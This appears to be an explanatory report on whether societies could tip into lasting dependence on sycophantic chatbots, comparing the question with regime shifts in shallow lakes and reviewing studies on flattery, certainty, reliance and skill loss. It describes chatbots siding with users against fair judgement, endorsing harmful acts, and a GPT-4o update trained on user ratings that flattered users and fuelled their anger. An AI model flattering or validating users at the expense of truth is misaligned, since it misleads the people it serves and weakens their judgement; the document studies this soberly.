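# Early warning signs that a society is tipping into dependence on sycophantic AI

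## Sycophantic AI, dependence and regime shifts

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, praise or side with its user more than the facts or a fair judge would support. Researchers study it mainly in large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now ask these chatbots about their work, their health and their quarrels. If enough people relied on them for their judgements, and lost the ability or the will to judge without them, a society might end up in a condition that is hard to leave. Ecologists have a theory of such changes, which they call regime shifts. A regime shift is a large, lasting change of a system from one self-maintaining state to another, and ecologists look for signs of it in lakes, reefs and drylands. Nobody has shown that AI has caused such a shift in any society, or that one is under way. Whether the theory applies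 to dependence on AI depends on how the terms are defined and on how regime shifts happen in lakes.

### What counts as sycophancy

Early descriptions of AI sycophancy were about opinions and facts. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who will do anything to please you in the short term, and Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 noted that language models tend to repeat back a user's preferred answer. The definition that caught on, from Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. A chatbot is sycophantic in this sense if it agrees with a user that Nice is the capital of France.

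In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a broader notion, social sycophancy, in which the system affirms the user's actions, perspective and self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you." The reply contradicts what the user said, so a test for agreement would miss it. It would also suit any user, whatever they had done.

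*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has given some cue about what they believe or want, the reply moves towards that cue, and the move makes the reply less honest or less careful with evidence, for instance by dropping a correction or leaving a shaky premise unexamined. Kindness alone is therefore not sycophantic, as when a chatbot sympathises with a user after a quarrel but says that the user owes an apology. Nor is agreeing with a user because they are right. The definition is harder to apply when no fact settles the question, because someone then has to judge what a fair reply would be. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of an online forum for some of their comparisons, which is workable but builds that forum's norms into the measure.

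### Use, dependence and dependence on flattery

Many people use AI for advice. According to surveys that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly a third of US teenagers talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked one about relationships. These figures measure reliance, which here means using AI for a task or judgement that people could do themselves or get elsewhere. Reliance can be sensible, and it can end quickly.

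Dependence is reliance that persists because the ability or willingness to manage without AI has declined. Usage figures cannot reveal it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) gives the example of two users who behave identically today, although one has just adopted AI after years of independent practice and the other has used it for so long that the skill has gone. Telling them apart requires measuring their unaided skill, meaning how well each performs the task without AI. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) similarly distinguishes what the user hands over to any tool, called reliance, from the competence that remains when the tool is withdrawn.

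The word "dependence" can be misleading even in good papers. In the title of the Cheng study, it refers to trust in the model and a stated intention to use it again, which participants reported right after reading its reply or chatting with it. These answers are a reason to expect more reliance, but they don't show that anyone had become less able to settle a quarrel alone.

People can also depend on a tool that doesn't flatter them, as a driver does who can no longer find the way without satellite navigation. A writer may enjoy a chatbot's praise without relying on its judgement, and still take the draft to a harsh editor. In sycophantic dependence, the condition discussed here, many people depend for their judgements on AI that favours their existing views, while independent sources of correction have weakened.

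Anyone who claimed that a society had shifted into this condition would need several kinds of observation together:

- In tests without AI, people judge worse than comparable people did before, or they decline to judge at all.
- The AI they consult sides with them more often than independent people who hear the same story.
- Friends, teachers, doctors and editors get asked less, or change fewer minds when they are asked.
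- The pattern lasts when conditions turn back, say because AI becomes dearer or its makers tone down the flattery.

The last item matters most, because without it people might only have a bad habit that they would drop as soon as it stopped benefiting them. It also has the least evidence. Even on the narrower question of skill, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* that existing experiments do not establish whether short-term effects turn into lasting losses.

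### The lake that turned

Shallow lakes are usually clear in their natural state, with plants growing on the bottom. Sewage and farm runoff add nutrients, mainly phosphorus, that feed algae. Yet the water may hardly change for a long time, as Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues explained in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001), because the plants keep the algae in check. They take up nutrients, hold the sediment in place and shelter the water fleas that graze on algae. Clear water in turn lets through the light that the plants need. Past a certain nutrient level, the water becomes too murky for the plants and they die back, so these protections disappear. Fish then eat the unsheltered water fleas and stir up mud as they search for food, which keeps the lake murky.

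Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, on average 1.5 metres deep, went from clear to murky and back. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, covers some thirty years of monitoring there. The lake's underwater meadows disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the inflow of phosphorus fell from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and the algae declined promptly. But the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept the sediment suspended. Plants returned only when phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre, starting in the shallowest parts. The whole lake did not clear until 1996, after intensive fishing had cut the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

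This history illustrates the theory's terms. The lake's state is what one would measure in it, such as plant cover, and a stable state is one the lake returns to after a small disturbance. Phosphorus is the driver, an outside condition whose change can push the system towards a tipping point. Between roughly 0.10 and 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus, the lake could be clear or turbid, depending on its past. This is bistability, in which a system has two stable states under the same outside conditions. A fold is the value of the driver at which a stable state disappears and the system must move to another. On this reading, Lake Veluwe has one fold near 0.20 as phosphorus rises and another near 0.10 as it falls. The gap between them produces hysteresis, meaning that returning the driver to its old value does not return the system to its old state.

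Ecologists picture this as a ball in a landscape. The ball's position is the state of the lake, the valleys are stable states, and the driver, phosphorus, shapes the ground. When phosphorus is low, there is a single valley, for clear water. As phosphorus rises, that valley shrinks and a second one, for turbid water, opens on the other side of a hill. A storm that tears out some of the plants pushes the ball uphill. The ball rolls back if the clear valley is wide, but the same storm pushes it over the hill once the valley is narrow. At the fold, the clear valley disappears and the ball rolls into the turbid one without any storm. The lake can be restored by lowering phosphorus until the turbid valley disappears too, or by pushing the ball back over the hill, as lake managers try to do when they remove most of the fish.

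Scheffer and colleagues use "resilience" for the size of the valley, meaning the largest disturbance the system can take without changing state. Resilience can shrink while the water looks the same, so people tend to blame the storm that comes before a collapse. At Lake Apopka in Florida, a hurricane in 1947 wiped out the water plants and probably triggered the collapse of water quality, but changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake vulnerable.

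The theory is disputed even for lakes. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and Jeppesen examined 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They found that algae follow nutrients closely over periods of several years, and that the idea of two alternative states adds no further explanation. This overall pattern does not rule out hysteresis in an individual lake, but Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect in Lake Veluwe. Lake Veluwe clearly illustrates what a tipping point would be, but it is a weaker argument for expecting one elsewhere.

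### From lake to society

Carried over to AI, the parts line up roughly like this:

| | Shallow lake | Society with sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| State | Plant cover, clarity of the water | How far people lean on AI for judgements, how well they judge without it, how much correction reaches them from elsewhere |
| Driver | Phosphorus | Quality, price or availability of AI |
| Disturbance | A storm, a sudden loss of fish | A long outage, a school term without AI, a scandal over a flattering model |
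| Feedback that holds the first state | Plants clear the water, and clear water feeds light to the plants | Practice keeps skill high, and skilled people gain less from AI |
| Feedback that holds the second state | Fish stir up mud, and murk keeps plants out | Lost practice makes AI more attractive; flattery may make contradiction from other people less welcome |

The entries about skill come from mathematical models. Frigerio and colleagues define the state by two numbers, the share of people who use AI and their average unaided skill, and the driver as the benefit of using AI. Krakauer uses the availability of the tool as the driver. Lambiotte finds that if AI becomes temporarily more worthwhile, say because it is cheap, people may keep relying on it after that advantage disappears, which is another example of hysteresis. These are all implications of the models. Krakauer rates the evidence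 for two stable states as only moderate and indirect, and that evidence comes from aviation.

The entries about flattery have less support, since none of these models has a term for it. It isn't obvious which row flattery belongs in. If AI companies set the agreeableness of their products permanently, it would be a driver, like phosphorus. If they tune their products to users' ratings, and users rate agreement highly, then the public's taste and the AI's agreeableness shape each other, and agreeableness is part of the state.

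### What the comparison needs

The lake is a useful comparison for AI only if three conditions hold. A reinforcing feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same, must be strong enough to create two stable states. The driver must change slowly, and recovery from a disturbance must be measurable.

Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, warn against the common practice of inferring a tipping point from a self-reinforcing loop alone. Something usually counteracts the loop, and a tipping point exists only if the loop is stronger. Deep lakes, for example, may respond smoothly to the same nutrients that tip shallow ones. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, the counteracting effect is that AI-assisted work becomes more alike, and so less valuable, as more people produce it. The population has two stable states only if the erosion of skill outweighs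 this loss of value, a condition that their equations define exactly. So even a perfect experiment showing that reliance weakens skill would not settle whether a tipping point exists.

The driver has to be external to the system, or at least slow compared with it. Phosphorus in a lake roughly meets this condition, but AI may not, and of the three conditions this is the one it seems most likely to fail. Frigerio and colleagues cite half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills that people stop practising, and institutions such as schools presumably adapt more slowly, but AI products also change from month to month. When a driver changes about as fast as the system responds, the system lags behind it, and the lag looks like hysteresis whether or not there are two stable states.

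As a system approaches a fold, it should recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. Most statistical warnings rely on this effect, called critical slowing down. To use it, somebody would have to measure how well people judge before, during and after an interruption of AI, on the same scale and more than once. This would provide a resilience signal, which measures how well the present state recovers from disturbance. The survey figures on teenagers and young adults are level signals, which measure how far a change has gone. A level signal can stay almost constant until the fold, just as the water of a shallow lake can stay clear until the plants collapse.

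The speed and size of a change are poor guides to whether a society has passed a tipping point. Millions of people may take up a chatbot within weeks of its release, simply because it was not available before, and drop it as quickly if it disappears, without any tipping point being involved. Reliance might also rise to a very high level over twenty years and fall back along the same path if AI got worse, so even a large change can be reversible. Some systems barely respond to a driver until it nears a critical level and then respond steeply, but without a fold, so a small step back in the driver undoes the jump. A real tipping point can also be slow by human standards. The vegetation of the Sahara collapsed between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, and Scheffer and Carpenter remark that even if this took a century, it was fast compared with the change in the Earth's orbit that drove it.

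These cases differ in how they reverse. Krakauer proposes testing this in individuals by increasing their access to a tool, reducing it again, and seeing whether their competence recovers along the same path by which it declined. For a whole society, the closest equivalent would be a steep and lasting rise in the price of AI.

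## How flattery could increase reliance on AI

A tipping point needs a reinforcing feedback, and flattery might supply one. The suspected loop has five steps:

1. A user tells a chatbot what they think or what they have done.
2. The chatbot affirms it.
3. The user feels more certain and trusts the chatbot more.
4. The user returns more often, and perhaps asks other people less.
5. The company notices that affirming replies please users, and trains or selects models that affirm more.

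Researchers have often measured directly how much chatbots affirm users. Their results on how flattery affects users' certainty depend on what they compare the flattering chatbot with. To study whether people return to a flattering chatbot, they have mostly asked people what they would do. The best evidence about companies is OpenAI's account of a single mistake. Nobody seems to have followed all five steps in the same group of people.

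Even if every step in the loop is real, the steps may have too little effect for the loop to matter. Suppose that one extra unit of flattery attracts some extra use, and that the company responds by adding another half unit, then a quarter, and so on. The total increase never exceeds two units. Flattery and reliance keep growing without limit only if each round adds at least as much as the round before.

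### How often chatbots take the user's side

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on three sets of messages. The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or an advice columnist. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

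The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the quarrels, and they endorsed the harmful acts in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear stand. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. Forum users answered that visitors should take their rubbish home, but OpenAI's GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable.

The study's best-known result, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread because the figure appears to be in percentage points. It seems to be the average of the gaps for the three sets of messages, which were 48, 51 and 47 points. On the requests for advice, the human replies approved of the user's action in 39 per cent of cases and the models in 77 to 94 per cent, with an average of about 87. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, but it means the models approved more than twice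 as often as people did.

These rates exclude replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, because human annotators could not reliably tell silent approval from neutrality. That removes 57 to 86 per cent of the models' replies to requests for advice and 68 per cent of the human ones. By Cheng and colleagues' counts, people explicitly approved in about 12 per cent of all their replies, and the models did so in 11 to 40 per cent, depending on the model. Most models still approve more often than people do, but the gap is much smaller, and it disappears for two of the 11 models.

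Newer models also tend to agree with users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with and without special instructions. On one benchmark, it agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time without instructions and 55 per cent when told to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, its accuracy was 60 per cent without instructions and 82 per cent with them.

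### Whether agreement makes people more certain

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to see how affirmation affects people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own. For some, the model was instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and for the others it was given the opposite instructions.

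After the live chat, people who had received approval rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. In one experiment the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. These participants trusted the writer more than those who thought it was an AI, but the reply did not sway them more.

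The comparison is the study's weak point because the chatbot that didn't flatter people told them they had behaved badly. The difference in people's certainty could therefore come from flattery raising it, criticism lowering it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, made by having a second model remove the approving language from each reply. Much of the effect of flattery disappears in this comparison. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Over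 three weeks of regular chats, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but no more certain than users of the neutral one.

So the disapproving chatbot may have produced much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. This is still uncertain, because blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of feeling in the right. Also, in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence about what to do next.

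The case that flattery affects certainty is stronger when people have to test an idea against facts. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to discover a hidden rule behind number sequences with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to supply confirming examples. People did better with random examples that fitted the true rule, because some clashed with their guesses.

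### A model of runaway certainty

By early 2026, a support group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which people became very confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that this could happen even to someone who reasons well.

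In the model, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and initially gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance. Vaccines are in fact safe. In each round, she states one of the two views, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot replies with one item of evidence, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. No single item is conclusive, because three in five point to the truth and two in five point the other way.

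Suppose the chatbot reports an item suggesting that vaccines are dangerous. The user thinks such an item has a probability of 3/5 if they are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so she multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5. The first item raises her odds from 1 to 1.5 and her belief from 50 to 60 per cent. A second raises her odds to 2.25 and her belief to 69 per cent. Once she has heard twelve more items suggesting danger than safety, she is more than 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

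With an impartial chatbot this hardly ever happens, because most of the evidence points to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks or invents an item that supports whatever the user has just said, so her belief begins to shape her evidence. If she believes in danger with probability *b*, and the chatbot flatters her in a share *π* of the rounds, the next item points to danger with probability

*πb* + (1 − *π*) × 0.4.

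If a chatbot flatters in half of the rounds, the formula gives 0.45 when the user's belief in the false claim is 50 per cent, so the evidence still tends to bring her back to the truth. At 60 per cent the formula gives 0.5, and above that the evidence tends to move her further from the truth. One misleading item at the start is enough to raise her belief to 60 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The share that ended in a catastrophic spiral rose from almost none with an impartial chatbot to half with one that always flattered. Restricting the chatbot to true items lowered the share, but it stayed above the impartial chatbot's, since a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to mention. Warning the user also helped, because a warned user soon notices extreme flattery and discounts it. But a chatbot that flattered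 in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds still caused more spirals than an impartial one.

The model depends on strong assumptions. The user hears only from the chatbot for a hundred rounds. Unless warned, she assumes it is impartial and never revises that opinion, however often it agrees with her, so she is rational only in the sense that she reasons correctly from a false premise. The conversation also has a fixed length, and she cannot choose to leave or come back, so the model can explain growing certainty but not growing reliance.

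*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) simulates a user who talks to a friend after talking to a chatbot. When the chatbot was fully sycophantic, ten rounds of conversation with the user shifted the friend's belief by about 10 per cent. Users who knew about sycophancy almost never became delusional themselves, but they distorted their friends' beliefs 85 to 95 per cent as much as users who didn't know. This would matter for sycophantic dependence because friends are one of the sources, independent of the chatbot, that can correct a user's beliefs.

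Konigsberg measures distortion as the difference between what a user's friend believes and what the friend would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. A user who distrusts the flattery, learns nothing and has nothing useful to pass on therefore also counts as a source of distortion. Some of the effect may be missing knowledge, which is less alarming than the spread of false beliefs.

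### Advice that moved people off their first choice

The strongest evidence against the loop comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). The researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30 that economists often study, such as dividing savings between a safe account and shares, or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For instance, someone with three dollars to share with a stranger might lean towards sending little or sending a lot. Participants then made the decision either straight away without a chatbot, after chatting with an ordinary one, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

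The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still moved people away from that leaning. Without a chat, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. The chat narrowed this gap by about a fifth. People also came closer to the correct answer when a decision had one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

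When extra flattery raised the share of supporting arguments to 77 per cent, people's choices barely converged, and they chose much as they would have without any chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people know roughly how much chatbots flatter and discount what they hear, so they still get the useful information. In support, they found that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly.

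This differs from the warning in Chandra and colleagues' model, where the user knows that the chatbot may flatter but has to work out how much within one conversation. If experience does teach people how much to discount flattery, a constant level of it should do little harm to decisions of this kind. A sudden increase could still mislead them until they adjust.

At first sight these results contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, but the two experiments asked rather different things:

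| | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A real quarrel from the participant's life | Ten mostly economic decisions |
| AI | GPT-4o with instructions to approve | An ordinary chatbot, and one with extra flattery |
| Main comparison | GPT-4o with instructions to disapprove | No chat |
| Outcome | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | The decision itself, often with money at stake |
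| Wish to use the AI again | Higher than after disapproval | Slightly lower with extra flattery |

Where the designs overlap, the studies find that more flattery keeps people closer to their first view. Only Conlon and Schwardmann's study can show whether talking to AI is worse than not talking to it, and for their tasks it was better. They found the same for decisions with a moral side, such as how to split three dollars with a stranger, but few people's self-image depends on such choices. A quarrel with a sister matters more to self-image, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have a larger effect where identity is at stake. Testing this would require letting people discuss their own quarrels with an ordinary chatbot and comparing them with people who had no chat.

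### Whether people come back

In a live chat study by Cheng and colleagues, people who received approval from the chatbot trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it for similar questions. Intending to use a chatbot again is not yet dependence, and people often don't act on such intentions.

Other experiments suggest people want only so much flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Fifty-five per cent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

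By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, knowing the choice might count. That difference is tiny and statistically weak, but it doesn't support the idea that people want ever more praise.

Naveed and Fain's results help reconcile these findings. In two studies with 398 participants, people found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the default. Two versions with added flattery scored no better than the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference, but the pattern fits the other experiments. Users seem to dislike a chatbot that flatters them less than they are used to, but to gain little from extra flattery. If this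 holds generally, companies have good reason to keep their models about as agreeable as they are now, but little reason to make them more agreeable.

An average may obscure the difference between users who dislike flattery and users who value it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines comments by people who had noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some had concluded that praise for every position made the feedback meaningless, while others valued the validation and felt better for it. If the first group leaves and the second stays, a company that studies only its remaining users will see demand for flattery rise even though nobody's preferences have changed.

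Ibrahim and colleagues also ran what they describe as the first experiment on the effects of flattery over several weeks. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People in every group that was asked still preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

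These shifts are small, and they concern attitudes more than behaviour. The change in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should have widened the difference from week to week. People did feel better understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory of earlier chats.

In a shorter experiment by the same team, after a single sycophantic conversation, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further. If they then didn't raise the problem with those people, those people would have no chance to disagree and could lose influence.

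None of this measures whether people would return to a chatbot by choice, since Ibrahim and colleagues set the number of sessions and paid a bonus for completing them. Fang and colleagues did record how much people chose to use a chatbot, in a four-week randomised study of chatbot use in general. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Loneliness may just as easily have caused the heavier use as resulted from it. The missing experiment would assign people to more or less flattering chatbots, let them choose how much to use them for some months, and then test how well they judge without them.

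### What companies reward

The feedback loop is complete only if users' approval changes the AI. This can happen through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write replies that score well. If the scores depend partly on users' ratings and users rate agreement highly, training will favour agreement even if nobody at the company wants it to.

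OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

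Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first public statement, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

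This is the best evidence that approval can make a model more sycophantic, though it is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and several changes came at once. Complaints and its own judgement led OpenAI to reverse the change within days, and it promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block them. But the change was abrupt, so people could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. A slow drift of the same size might not have caused any complaints.

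So far there is little sign that models are becoming more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues infer that training on users' satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing, and that developers have little incentive to correct this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, which is consistent with the inference about training, but they found no upward trend since 2024. Their test covers only first replies, mostly about economic decisions, so it could miss a change in long, personal conversations.

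If users' approval levels off once they get about as much flattery as they do now, the amount of flattery will probably stay constant. Reliance could still grow, for instance if people who stop practising a skill find it harder to manage without AI.

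## How reliance could erode skill and shared knowledge

Reliance on AI could reinforce itself even if chatbots never flattered anyone. People who hand a task to AI get less practice at it, so they become worse at doing it alone, which gives them more reason to hand it over next time. Reliance may also reduce shared knowledge. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of a public forum, the forum gains no answer for other people to find or for later AI models to train on.

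Disuse reinforces itself only if using AI weakens people's unaided skill and weaker skill leads them to use AI more. Experiments have mostly tested whether skill weakens. Typically, researchers give people AI, take it away and test how they manage without it. To find out whether weaker skill increases use, they would have to offer the AI again and see whether the people who had lost the most skill used it most.

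### Learning less and giving up sooner

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's news report *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers.

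When the researchers withdrew the AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had one. The tutor version largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students without the tutor version's safeguards had tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch".

These students were practising material from their current lessons, so the lower grades mainly show that they learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had. The difference matters for a society because people who have lost a skill may get it back by practising, but people who never learned it need teaching from someone who still has it. Some models don't separate the two. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), for example, uses the 17 per cent to calculate a rate of forgetting per session, although the students could hardly have forgotten material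 they had not yet learned.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults, mostly on fractions. In the first, some participants solved 12 problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then lost the AI without warning and had three more problems to solve. They solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

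That comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and almost anybody could pass with the AI's help. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, so the group with AI kept more of its weak members. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an easy fractions test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 per cent for people who had used AI, against 77 per cent for the others), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76 per cent of the final questions correctly, against 89 per cent for the others, and skipped more of them.

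How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. People who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, and the few who ignored it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group. Perhaps they were better at fractions or more interested in them, although their scores beforehand were not significantly different. Differences in skill or interest may also explain part of the answer-seekers' poor result.

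Participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping a problem. Skipping is therefore better evidence about their willingness to work than about their ability. A loss of willingness can also amount to dependence, but only if it lasts, which the study could not show because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about 15 minutes of AI use. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder and asking for help again more tempting. This would be a reinforcing loop that acts much faster than the decay of a skill, but they did not test this explanation.

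### Doctors who already had the skill

Evidence that people lose a skill they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

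The software was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 of those examinations done in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 done in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

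The drop may have another cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found the drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other changes in the patients or the effect of a heavier workload. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, lost skill could explain it only if the loss outweighed all the help the software gave. Different patients or busier doctors, however, could have lowered the detection rate both with and without the AI.

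Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing recovery. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
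|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the doctors no longer had the AI, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided performance fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would be the opposite of hysteresis. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

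Autopilot, an older kind of automation, seems to have eroded some skills more than others. In a study of airline pilots that Park and colleagues cite, 38 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness after years of flying with autopilot, though they had once mastered these tasks. The pilots kept their manual flying skills much better. A society that relied on AI for everything from arithmetic to moral advice would probably lose some abilities quickly and others hardly at all, so a single average of unaided skill could be misleading.

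### How private answers could drain public knowledge

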